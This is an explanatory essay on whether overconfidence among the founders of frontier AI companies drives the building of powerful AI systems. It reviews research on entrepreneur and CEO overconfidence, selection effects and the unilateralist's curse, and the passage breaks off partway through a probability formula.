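# Founder psychology and the culture of frontier AI companies: whether overconfidence drives the development of powerful systems

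## The claim and the terms it uses

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several leaders of these companies have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone or bring down civilisation, and they continue to build it. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, according to Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In November 2026 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. In the same essay, they called for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people.

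One common explanation for why companies develop powerful AI systems is that the people behind them are overconfident. On this account, founders are unusually optimistic and hire staff who share their optimism, so danger gets less attention than it should. If this is right, changing who runs the companies, or whose judgement counts inside them, would change how safe AI turns out to be. But if something else drives development, new leaders would soon behave much like the old ones.

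The companies are few, and their founders' careers overlap. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs. Altman, Brockman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI years earlier, started xAI in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. Meta also trains large models, but Mark Zuckerberg founded it in 2004 as a social network, so a theory about people who set out to build powerful AI fits it less well.

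### The explanation from overconfidence

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give the fullest version of the claim. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans, would kill everyone if anyone built it now, so they need to explain why people would try to build something that would kill them too. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (Soares and Yudkowsky, 2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with who starts companies. People who overestimate their chance of success are more likely to try. Some people already thought in 2015 that aligning a superintelligence (getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend) might be as difficult as launching a rocket, and Soares and Yudkowsky write that none of them founded OpenAI. They say almost all the people who did start companies had heard the arguments for danger and found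 some way to convince themselves that things would be fine.

Soares and Yudkowsky think that people in the AI companies have grown used to a level of risk that engineers in any mature field would refuse. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe. Soares and Yudkowsky also think that the companies' leaders rely on an attractive high-level idea of why the problem will be easy, instead of a detailed plan. They base these views on conversations with many of the founders and on historical parallels, such as Thomas Midgley, who gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. They present their account as a guess about other people's minds. They don't think the founders are especially reckless, but that they have ordinary start-up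 optimism in a field where failure would do far more harm than usual.

Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, reaches a similar view from law and economics in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout asks whether insurers could make frontier developers more careful, and lists founders' psychology among several pressures that now make them less careful than they should be. The industry is young and has had no major accident to learn from. Venture capital funds depend on a few enormous successes, so they reward founders who take long shots and grow fast. Trout also describes a version of the winner's curse, in which the developer most willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably also the one who most underestimates the risk. Trout wants the law to require insurance because overconfident people buy less of it than they should.

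Put together, the explanation has four links:

1. Founders of frontier AI companies are more confident than the evidence warrants.
2. Founding and hiring select for such people.
3. Companies that such people lead give danger less attention.
4. With other people in charge, development would have been slower or safer.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. Selection, for instance, may favour optimism about the speed of progress. AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, which pulls experts' forecasts towards early dates. But someone can expect powerful AI soon and dread it, so a field full of people who expect fast progress need not be relaxed about danger.

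The claim that other people in charge would have made a difference needs the most separate support. Even if founders' overconfidence leads their companies to neglect danger, replacing the founders might change little. If Google would have built the same systems a year later, more cautious people at OpenAI would have delayed them by only a year. Soares and Yudkowsky end by saying that it doesn't matter how the executives excuse what they do, since people with wealth or ambition have always done reckless things. Their case against building superintelligence doesn't depend on its builders being unusually overconfident.

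### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" covers three ideas. The standard classification comes from *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008), which reviewed the psychological literature and found that researchers had been measuring different things and assuming a common cause.

Overestimation means thinking that your ability, performance or chance of success is higher than it is. For example, a student overestimates her score if she thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three. About 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation. In AI, a chief executive overestimates if he gives his company an 80% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control when its methods would work half the time. Amodei's (2026) belief, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that "with the right choices" the risks of AI can become very small may be an example.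 Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, Amodei overestimates what careful developers can manage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful view more than he argues for it, though that doesn't make the view false.

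Overplacement means wrongly thinking that you are better than others. Only about 5% of overconfidence studies looked at it, though a separate literature covers the "better-than-average" effect. If the heads of four AI companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least three are mistaken. Amodei writes that Anthropic, by building carefully and drawing rivals into a "Race to the Top" on safety, could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. This is overplacement only if he is wrong that Anthropic is better than its competitors, and good enough to offset the speed that another strong competitor adds to the field.

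Overprecision means being too sure that your estimate is right. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true figure less than half the time. A founder who is 90% sure that AI will cure most major diseases in five to ten years would be overprecise if the evidence allows anything from four years to forty, even if the founder has the most likely date exactly right.

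Evidence for one kind of overconfidence is not evidence for the others, and may even suggest the opposite. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others. In one experiment they cite, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6% on average, although one student in each pair had to win.

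Their explanation doesn't assume that people are vain. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 2. Each person senses that they did badly but doesn't fully trust that feeling, so they guess 3, between the feeling and their original expectation. They know even less about how everyone else did, so their guess for the others stays closer to 5, at perhaps 4. Everyone has overestimated their own score by a point and ranked themselves below average. On easy tasks, people instead underestimate their scores and rank themselves above average.

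Making superintelligence safe is presumably a hard task, so if founders were like the quiz takers, they would be too hopeful about their own chances and too modest about how they compare with their rivals. The comparison is loose, because the quiz takers had finished their quiz and no founder has finished making superintelligence safe. Still, even if founders are too hopeful about the problem, the comparison is a reason not to infer that they also wrongly think themselves safer than their competitors.

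### Misjudged odds and accepted risks

All three kinds of overconfidence are errors of belief, whereas risk tolerance is a preference, the willingness to accept a known chance of loss. A mountaineer who knows the death rate on a peak and climbs anyway has not misjudged the odds.

Trout does not separate overconfidence from risk tolerance, crediting founders in one sentence with "famously high risk-tolerance, optimism, overconfidence". But Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, read the literature as mostly finding no difference in risk attitudes between entrepreneurs and other people, with some studies finding entrepreneurs more cautious. They warn that these studies leave out entrepreneurs who failed. The distinction between overconfidence and risk tolerance matters for Trout's remedy, which is insurance. An insurer who prices risk well can correct a founder who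 has the odds wrong, but a founder who already knows and accepts the odds would change course only if the premium or the policy's conditions made carelessness expensive.

A long shot can also be a sensible bet for someone with ordinary tastes. Say a venture costs $1 million, has a 5% chance of returning $100 million, and otherwise returns nothing. The expected return is $5 million, five times the stake. Nineteen in twenty people who take this bet will lose their money, even if none of them misjudged anything. Hogarth and Karelaia list bets with a low chance of winning and a large payoff among the economic explanations of why so many people start businesses that fail.

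The founder of an AI company gets a large share of the gains if the technology succeeds, while nearly all of the loss in a catastrophe falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Building it can therefore be a reasonable gamble for the founder and a terrible one for everyone else, even if the founder estimates the probabilities correctly. Some people in the field also weigh the outcomes differently. Soares and Yudkowsky quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humanity. A better forecast would not change that view, because it is a value judgment.

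### What a catastrophe estimate can show

A catastrophe estimate, or "p(doom)", is a person's stated probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates refer to different events, so ranking speakers by their figures would mean little. Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" was about extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, so it assumes such AI arrives. Veiga reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at 10%. His estimate also depends on whether the technology arrives by then. The phrase TechRadar quotes from Amodei in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* might include disasters that most people survive.

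Overconfidence is a gap between a belief and the evidence, so a founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% can still be overconfident. That estimate is far too hopeful if the evidence, fairly weighed, supports 60%, while an estimate of 1% is slightly too gloomy if the evidence supports 0.5%. Soares and Yudkowsky compare the founder who says 20% to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses letters from worried engineers, and allows "maybe a 20 percent chance" of running into trouble. They think a contractor would give that figure because he can't deny the risk and doesn't want to alarm anyone.

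A founder can also believe that AI poses a high risk to the world while being optimistic about their own company. Trout defines optimistic people as those who judge the average risk correctly and believe that their own is lower. For example, a founder could put the chance of an AI disaster at 20% and be nearly certain that some other company would cause it.

That private comparison probably influences the decision to build more than the headline figure does. Amodei holds that the risk depends on who builds the technology and how, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Suppose a founder thinks the risk is 25% with his company in the field and 30% without it. He sees the five-point difference as the justification for founding the company. He could be right about the 25% but wrong that his company lowers the risk, in which case the company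 should not exist.

It is hard to establish whether anyone's estimate is too low, because there is no record to check it against. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about one time in five, but forecasts of human extinction can't be tested that way. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Veiga quotes, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of losing control of AI as "unusually ambiguous". The charge that founders underrate the danger therefore depends on a prior view of how dangerous AI is. Soares and Yudkowsky think disaster is close to certain, and by that standard 20% is wildly optimistic, while someone who puts the danger at 2% would call the same founders alarmists. Soares and Yudkowsky also argue, without relying on their own estimate, that engineers who can offer only hunches about whether their project will kill people are not ready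 to build it. That is a good argument for caution, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't establish whether the hunches are too high or too low. Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, such as the same leaders' forecasts on questions that have since been settled, or the estimates of people who know as much and have less at stake.

### Rival explanations

Developers may have reasons other than overconfidence for building powerful AI systems. They may expect rivals to build the technology anyway, so that stopping alone would give up their lead and prevent nothing. Money, fame and influence can also keep people working on something they believe is dangerous. Or leaders may sincerely and reasonably believe that building carefully is better than the alternatives. Amodei (2026) takes this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building would forgo enormous benefits or leave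 AI to authoritarian powers. Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that some leaders who talk about the end of the world don't really believe what they are saying.

Several of these explanations could be true of one person at once, but they lead to different expectations. If the race explains founders' conduct, cautious and bold founders should end up behaving alike once they are in it. If money explains it, their conduct should change when the incentives do. Leaders whose belief is reasonable should change course when the evidence turns against them. Amodei says, for example, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

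## What research on entrepreneurs and chief executives has found

Economists and psychologists have studied overconfidence in business by surveying thousands of business owners, setting up small markets in the laboratory, and comparing chief executives' beliefs with their companies' results. There are too few founders of frontier AI companies for studies on that scale, so research on other businesses is the closest evidence on how common overconfidence is among founders, and on whether it leads them to start companies or develops afterwards.

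### Owners' estimates of their own chances

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become owners of small businesses, mostly by starting or buying them. They asked each owner to rate the business's odds of success from 0 to 10 chances in 10. Of the owners, 81% gave odds of 7 in 10 or better, and 33% gave 10 in 10. Only 39% gave odds of 7 in 10 or better for "any business like yours". The average answer was 8.1 for the owner's own business and 5.9 for similar ones. Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of new businesses last more than five years under the same owner.

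The comparison with the survival record suggests overestimation, but it is imprecise. Cooper and colleagues didn't define success or set a deadline, and the survival studies often counted a sold business as discontinued, even though its owner might call the sale a success. The comparison with similar businesses is stronger evidence of overconfidence, because owners were asked about "success" for both their own business and others like it. Of the owners surveyed, 68% thought their odds were better than those of similar businesses, and 5% thought they were worse. Some of the 68% were surely right, but unless the survey happened to reach unusually good businesses, the owners as a group showed overplacement.

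Badly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones. Earlier research had linked education, experience and capital to success, but nine such factors together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave. If the confident owners had good reasons that a survey can't measure, these factors should have explained more.

The owners had been in business for a median of 12 months when they answered, so the survey can't show that confidence made them start. Cooper and colleagues suspected that much of the owners' confidence developed after they started. People tend to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it, as researchers have found among voters, job seekers and people betting on horses. If committing to a venture makes people hopeful about it, more cautious people chosen to run AI companies may grow more hopeful too.

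Cooper and colleagues also drew on research that found entrepreneurs to be only moderate risk takers who believe strongly that they control their own fate. Such people don't see themselves as gambling, because they expect their own skill to decide the result. Amodei similarly holds that the danger of AI depends on who builds it and how. This similarity is not evidence against his view, since some risks do depend on the skill of the person taking them.

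Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2007), in *"I think I can, I think I can"*, used population surveys from 18 countries to study people who had not yet established a business as well as those who were trying to. Across countries, the strongest predictor they examined of whether a person was starting a business was the belief that one has the skills, knowledge and ability to do so. New businesses were less likely to survive in the countries where more people held this belief. They concluded that some countries have many start-ups partly because their people are more overconfident. But the survival result compares countries rather than individuals, and new firms might also fail more often in a country with many start-ups because they crowd one another out, even if every founder judged their own skills correctly.

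### A market-entry game

Surveys can't easily separate overconfidence from a taste for risk, since a person might start a doubtful business for either reason. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) separated the two with a game. Before each round, they told a group of players, mostly students, how many places the market had. Each player then decided, without talking to the others, whether to enter. Players who stayed out neither won nor lost money. They ranked the entrants, and those who ranked high enough to get a place shared $50, with higher ranks getting more. Every other entrant lost $10.

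In some rounds, chance alone set the ranks. In others, the ranks depended on how well the players did on a test of puzzles or trivia taken after all the rounds. The money on offer was the same either way. The entrants together made an average profit of $16.87 per round when rank was random and an average loss of $1.56 when it depended on skill.

Under the rules, total profit is $50 − $10 × (*E* − *c*), where *E* is the number of entrants and *c* is the number of places, as long as *E* is at least *c*. A profit of $16.87 therefore means about 3.3 more entrants than places, and a loss of $1.56 means about 5.2. So about two more people entered each round when they thought their own skill would decide the outcome.

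The evidence for overconfidence is that the same people entered more often when rank depended on skill than when it was random. Risk tolerance can't explain the difference, because the prizes and losses didn't change. The simplest explanation is that many players expected better ranks than they could all achieve, which is overplacement. The loss in the skill rounds doesn't show overconfidence on its own. If players cared only about their average winnings, and each had the same chance of any rank, they would keep entering until total profit fell to about zero, which happens with five more entrants than places. The skill rounds came close to that level.

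The difference was larger in sessions where Camerer and Lovallo had told people beforehand that skill at trivia would matter, so the people who came thought they were good at it. These participants seem to have forgotten that everyone else had come for the same reason, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect. Founders of AI companies may be prone to it too. Someone who starts a company out of unusual concern for safety may compare it with a typical technology firm, when its actual rivals include other companies started for the same reason.

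Some researchers question whether founders are biased. Chwolka and Raith set out to "debunk the myth of the overconfident entrepreneur" and give more weight to the information founders have when they decide. Hogarth and Karelaia argue that patterns of market entry and failure don't prove bias.

### Why feedback doesn't cure it

Business owners see their sales every month, so they should learn to correct bad forecasts. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, tested this by following about 1,000 firms in Utah for 13 months. The typical firm was seven years old and had two employees besides the founder. Each month the owners forecast their revenue for the next four weeks and gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain it. They later reported their actual revenue.

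The median owner overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5 percentage points, which compounds to almost 80% over a year. Among firms at least seven years old, the median error was still 4 points, although most new firms fail before reaching that age. The owners were also overprecise, giving forecast ranges about 21 percentage points narrower than the variation in their revenue justified.

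The main analysis by Yang and colleagues may exaggerate the overestimation because it treats the owner's growth goal as a forecast, and people often set goals they only hope to reach. They report that their main results also hold with other kinds of forecast and when they paid owners for accuracy.

Yang and colleagues compared the small-firm owners in their study with managers of larger companies. Earlier research had found that the finance chiefs of major corporations were also overprecise, or too sure of their forecasts, by 27.7 points. But a survey of large firms had found no overestimation on average. Overprecision therefore seems common in business generally, while systematically optimistic forecasts seem more typical of people who run their own small firms. If the pattern carries over to AI, a company's leaders might make less optimistic forecasts as it grows, without getting any better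 at judging how wrong those forecasts could be.

Memory helps explain why owners keep overestimating. When Yang and colleagues asked owners in the control group how far off their last forecast had been, the median answer was zero. Owners who remembered smaller errors also tended to overestimate more.

Yang and colleagues tried correcting these memories by showing a randomly chosen group of owners their real forecast errors every month, but the owners' overestimation didn't fall. These owners could no longer believe that they had forecast well, but they could still blame events outside their control. Those who blamed outside causes more also overestimated more. This link was not significant among owners who hadn't seen their errors.

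Another randomly chosen group did a monthly exercise in thinking scientifically about their business. They first explained what made the business unique and wrote down hypotheses about it, then tried to test them. Owners who put more into the first part became less overprecise but overestimated more. Yang and colleagues think this is because the exercise encouraged contrarian views, which can strengthen beliefs that were already too hopeful. Owners who put more into the testing overestimated less. Yang and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is not a fixed trait and that the right practices can reduce it.

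This result suggests that replacing a founder is not the only remedy, and that a company can't rely on experience to correct its leader, even on a question as simple as next month's sales. The leaders of AI companies can use the method that worked in Utah to test some of their beliefs about their present models, but they can't use it to test the belief that a future superintelligence will stay under control unless they find a smaller experiment whose result is relevant to it.

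### What overconfident chief executives do

Overconfidence may affect founding a company and running one differently. In *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022) conducted a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 62 studies to estimate overall effects. They examined overestimation, overplacement and overprecision separately in three phases of building a business, and found that the effects varied. Evidence that overplacement draws people into a market is therefore little help in judging whether overprecision harms the company later.

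Most research on people who already run companies is about chief executives of large firms, who rarely fill in questionnaires about their confidence. Researchers often instead use a measure that Malmendier and Tate developed from stock options, which let executives buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Because a chief executive's pay and career already depend heavily on the company, it is usually prudent to use the options once the share price has risen well above the fixed price, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives who kept their options at that point as overconfident.

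This measure has the advantage of relying on what executives do with their own money. But an executive might also hold on because of inside knowledge, a liking for risk, or a wish to reassure investors. The measure identifies confident people, but it doesn't show whether their confidence is mistaken, which it must be to count as overconfidence.

*Chief Executive Officer Proactive Personality and Acquisitions* cites Malmendier and Tate's finding that managers who were overconfident by this measure were 65% more likely to buy other companies. Overconfident executives also seem to innovate more. Galasso and Simcoe (2011), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, studied large American companies between 1980 and 1994 and found that those with overconfident chief executives had more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The link was stronger in more competitive industries. Hirshleifer,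 Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that such companies spent more on research and also got more patents and citations for the same spending. This held only in innovative industries.

Li and Zhang (2022), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Innovation Outcomes*, studied Chinese firms from 2009 to 2016 and found that overconfident chief executives increased innovation in technological areas that were new to the firm, but not in areas where it already worked. They found no significant effect in state-owned firms, and the effect disappeared in firms whose internal controls were very strong or very weak. For AI, the study offers some support for the idea that overconfident people are more likely to push into unfamiliar technology. It also suggests that whether their confidence makes any difference can depend on the organisation around them.

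Overconfidence can also make people stop trying. Deck and Bregu (2025), in *The Discouraging Effect of Overconfidence*, point out that someone who is very sure of their own ability may take a failure as a sign that the task is impossible. Suppose two inventors each think there is a 50% chance that a machine can be built. If it can be, one believes she would succeed 90% of the time, and the other believes he would succeed 50% of the time. After a single failure, she should lower her estimate that the machine is possible to about 9%, but he should lower his only to about 33%, because failure is weaker evidence for someone who expected to fail more often. Deck and Bregu's laboratory experiment broadly supported the theory, although participants were generally too slow to try again whatever they believed. Self-confidence alone therefore doesn't explain why AI founders have persisted. They also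 needed to believe that the technology was possible, and the steady improvement of their models gave them good reason to.

### Whether it pays

In *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues (2022) combined 199 studies of overconfident chief executives and found that their companies performed better on average. This was partly because these executives took more strategic risks, which tended to improve performance. The effect was generally stronger where chief executives had more managerial discretion, meaning freedom to act on their own beliefs without being overruled. This is relevant to AI because some founders have unusual control over their companies.

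Another meta-analysis, *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023), combined 50 samples and found a small correlation of 0.13 between a chief executive's overconfidence and the company's performance, after correcting for measurement error. If both followed bell curves, about 54 of every 100 companies with a more overconfident chief executive than usual would do better than the typical company, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. The correlation varied widely with circumstances, and in some settings it may be slightly negative.

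Miao and colleagues traced the effect through entrepreneurial orientation, a company's tendency to innovate, take risks and act before its competitors do. Overconfident chief executives led companies that were somewhat more entrepreneurial (a path coefficient of 0.20, where 0 means no link), and more entrepreneurial companies performed somewhat better (0.27). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of overconfidence on performance of about 0.05.

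| Samples in Miao and colleagues' analysis | Number of samples | Corrected correlation with performance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| High-technology industries | 2 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| Low-technology industries | 4 | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.37 |
| Malmendier and Tate's measure | 20 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Adapted versions of that measure | 20 | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
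| Other measures of overconfidence | 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.31 |

The high-technology row would be the most useful for AI, but it is based on two samples, and its correlation is too small to distinguish from zero. The differences between industries and between measures were not statistically significant either.

Correlations like these also don't show that the confidence was mistaken. If a chief executive holds on to her options because she expects the company to do well, and it does, she may have been right. A company's success can also make its chief executive confident, which would produce the same correlation.

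Miao and colleagues illustrate the mixed record with Steve Jobs, a successful innovator who insisted that the Apple III have no fan or air vents so it would run quietly. The computer overheated until connections between its chips melted. Apple survived and went on to sell better computers. Average performance across many companies can look good despite such mistakes by overconfident leaders, as long as the companies can recover. Soares and Yudkowsky worry that a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to recover from it.

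### Hard tasks and easy tasks

These studies found that entrepreneurs were overconfident about both their own chances and how they compared with others. In Moore and Healy's research, by contrast, people who overestimated their scores on a hard quiz tended to rank themselves below others.

Moore and Healy's model explains this by splitting a person's score into two parts, how easy the test is for everyone and how well this person does compared with others. After the test, the person has only a rough sense of their score. Let *D* be how uncertain they were about the test's difficulty before taking it, *A* how much people differ from one another, and *N* how unreliable their sense of their own performance is, each measured as a variance.

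If the test feels harder than expected, a sensible person should move the estimate of their own score towards what they felt by this fraction of the distance:

(*D* + *A*) / (*D* + *A* + *N*).

For other people's scores the right fraction is smaller, because part of the bad result may be peculiar to this person:

*D* / (*D* + *A* + *N*).

If the three variances are equal, the fractions are two thirds and one third. These fractions give the guesses of 3 and 4 for the quiz on which everyone expected to score 5 but scored 2.

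Starting a business is hard, yet most of the owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey rated their own businesses above similar ones. The model can allow for this because its prediction depends on whether things seem to go worse than expected, and the owners may have had an encouraging first year. Also, people who thought they were worse than average had probably decided not to start a business.

The model predicts that AI founders will underrate themselves relative to rivals only if they can sense how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe. They can't yet observe how well they are doing at that task, only how well they control today's models, which may be easier.

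Suppose, with the same equal variances, that founders expected 5 out of 10, and today's AI systems suggest to them that they are heading for 8, when the real result with superintelligence would be 2. Under the model, they then guess 7 for themselves and 6 for their rivals. They would be much too hopeful about the problem and would also think themselves safer than everyone else. So even if superintelligence is very hard to make safe, whether AI founders suffer from overplacement depends on whether their experience so far has been worse or better than they expected, and on how much that experience reveals about the harder task.

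### Applying the research to AI founders

The businesses in these studies were very different from frontier AI companies. Nearly half of those in Cooper and colleagues' survey were in retail, and the median owner had invested slightly more than $20,000. Founders who need large sums for computing must first persuade investors, who might reject the most unrealistic plans or prefer the boldest ones. Camerer and Lovallo's players were risking $10 on a quiz. An experiment with such small stakes can show that a tendency exists, but not how strong it is when a person has years to think and experts to consult.

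Option holdings are a poor guide to AI founders' beliefs. A founder may keep shares to retain control of the company or because they are hard to sell. More generally, *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (2022) warns that people can easily blame bias for a bad strategic decision in hindsight, but few experiments test that explanation directly.

An even more basic difference is that the owners and chief executives were confident that their companies would succeed, whereas the worry about AI founders is that they are too confident about safety. Confidence in success needn't bring confidence about safety, and can even reduce it. Someone who is sure that their company will build superintelligence within a few years has more reason to fear it than someone who expects the project to fail. The research supports the view that founders tend to think they will achieve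 what they set out to do. It supports the charge of carelessness only if they set out to build AI safely and overestimate how well they will do so.

The people who bear the losses are different too. Shopkeepers who are too hopeful mostly harm themselves. Yang and colleagues estimate that overestimation led the owners they studied to work too many hours, and that removing it would be worth about $1,000 a month to the typical owner. If some overconfident founders lose their savings while others create useful new products, society as a whole may gain from their overconfidence. The meta-analyses of chief executives measure performance by things such as profit, growth and share price, so a company could score well while endangering other people.

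Some researchers have begun to study harm to outsiders. *Does overconfident CEO lead to corporate environmental misconducts?* (2024) examines damage to the environment, and *How does CEO power and overconfidence affect the systemic risk* (2022) examines the danger that one financial institution's troubles will spread to others. According to the 2022 paper, few studies had looked at how chief executives' biases affect risk to the financial system. These cases are closer to AI than a failed shop is, because a bank's chief executive, like an AI company's, can make a bet that looks good for the company and bad for everyone else.

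Finally, these findings are about averages. Even in a survey where a third of owners thought they were certain to succeed, about a quarter gave their own business the same odds as similar ones, and a few gave it worse odds. Only a handful of people run frontier AI companies, and any of them could be an exception.

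## How the most optimistic developers come to lead without anyone being biased

The founders of AI companies could overestimate safety even if they are no more optimistic by temperament than anyone else. Suppose a hundred engineers each estimate how safely they could build a powerful AI system. Some guess too high and some too low, and the errors cancel out. If only the engineers with the highest estimates start companies, this selection effect means that most founders will have guessed too high.

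### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Hogarth and Karelaia modelled this for ordinary businesses. In their model, each potential entrepreneur has a true level of skill, *Y*, which she can't observe, and an estimate of it, *X*. Across the population, both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average estimate equals the average skill. The correlation between them, *ρ*, measures how accurate the estimates are. If *ρ* is 1, everyone knows their own skill, and if it is 0, the estimates are unrelated to skill.

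In Hogarth and Karelaia's model, a business succeeds if its owner's skill is above a threshold. Entering the market costs a fixed amount, and a successful owner earns more the further her skill exceeds the threshold. A person enters if her estimate of her skill, *X*, is above a cut-off at which she would expect to break even. They calculated this cut-off for various markets and simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people for each.

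In their toughest market, only the most skilled 16% of people could succeed. When *ρ* was 0.5 and entry was cheap, the cut-off for entering was an estimated skill of 2.2, so just 1.4% of people entered. More than a third of them failed. Although the population was unbiased, 93% of the entrants had overestimated their skill, by 1.3 standard deviations on average. Everyone who failed had overestimated, because they needed an estimate above 2.2 to enter and a true skill below 1 to fail. Of those who succeeded, 88% had also overestimated. About 15% of the people who stayed out would have succeeded, but surveys of business owners miss them.

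Hogarth and Karelaia then made the population underconfident by lowering the average estimate by 0.9 standard deviations. Only about one person in a thousand now entered the toughest market, but 22% of those entrants still failed, and 81% had overestimated their skill. The population was underconfident on average, but most of the few who entered were exceptions, although Hogarth and Karelaia describe the result as excess entry "even when everyone is underconfident". In an easy market, entrants from an underconfident population underestimated their skill on average.

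The effect is larger when people know less about their own skill. In the toughest market, entrants from the unbiased population overestimated their skill by 0.2 standard deviations when *ρ* was 0.9 and by 2.3 when it was 0.3. Hogarth and Karelaia therefore expect active entrepreneurs to look especially overconfident after a technological change. AI seems to be an extreme case, because founders have so little to base their estimates on.

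However, the overestimates in this model are in *X*, the raw estimate, which a sensible person would discount. If *ρ* is 0.5, someone whose raw estimate is 2.2 should expect her true skill to be about 1.1. Entrants who believed the discounted figure would be right on average. More than a third of them would still fail, but taking that risk can be sensible. Founders are overconfident only if they take their raw estimates at face value, and we can't learn from the model whether they do.

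Hogarth and Karelaia make a related objection to Camerer and Lovallo's market game. When a market has few places, more people can sensibly enter if skill decides the outcome than if chance does, because some of them have good reason to think they are skilled.

Chwolka and Raith (2022) point out in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions* that overconfident people may be a minority of founders even if overconfidence makes people much more likely to start companies. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 potential founders are overconfident, and 20% of them start a company, compared with 5% of the other 900. Then only 20 of the 65 founders are overconfident.

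### Choosing between plans

A similar effect can arise when one person compares several options. Van den Steen (2004) showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that someone who picks the plan that seems most likely to succeed will tend to have overestimated its chances. Suppose a founder is considering three ways of making AI safe. Each has a 50% chance of working, and her estimates of those chances have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the plan she likes best will seem to have a 58% chance of working, or 65% if she considers ten such plans.

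This choice-driven overoptimism can also look like overplacement. If two founders choose different safety plans, each thinks the other's plan is worse and so expects to do better. Van den Steen finds that the same mechanism leads people to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside events, as some of the Utah business owners did.

People in Van den Steen's model are rational but start from different beliefs, so they don't take a rival's disagreement as a sign that they are mistaken. A founder who did would lower her estimate.

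The argument also applies to careers. Someone worried about AI could start a company, do research at a university or campaign for regulation, and people will tend to overrate what their chosen path can do for safety. This applies to campaigners as well as founders, so the argument gives no reason to trust critics of AI companies more than the founders.

### The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse

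The winner's curse is that the winning bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the value of what is for sale. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth $100 million, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $10 million. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the five will typically be about $112 million. A company that bids its full estimate will probably win only when it has overestimated the field's value.

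*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) extends this idea to actions that affect everyone. If any one of several people can take a step alone, and each acts on their own judgement, then the person most optimistic about it decides for all of them. The group will take the step too often, even if everyone in it wants only the common good. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a few European rabbits in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

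Let *V* be the true value to the world of building some AI system. Each of *N* developers estimates *V* with an independent random error and builds if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, each developer decides against building with probability *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of them builds is:

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

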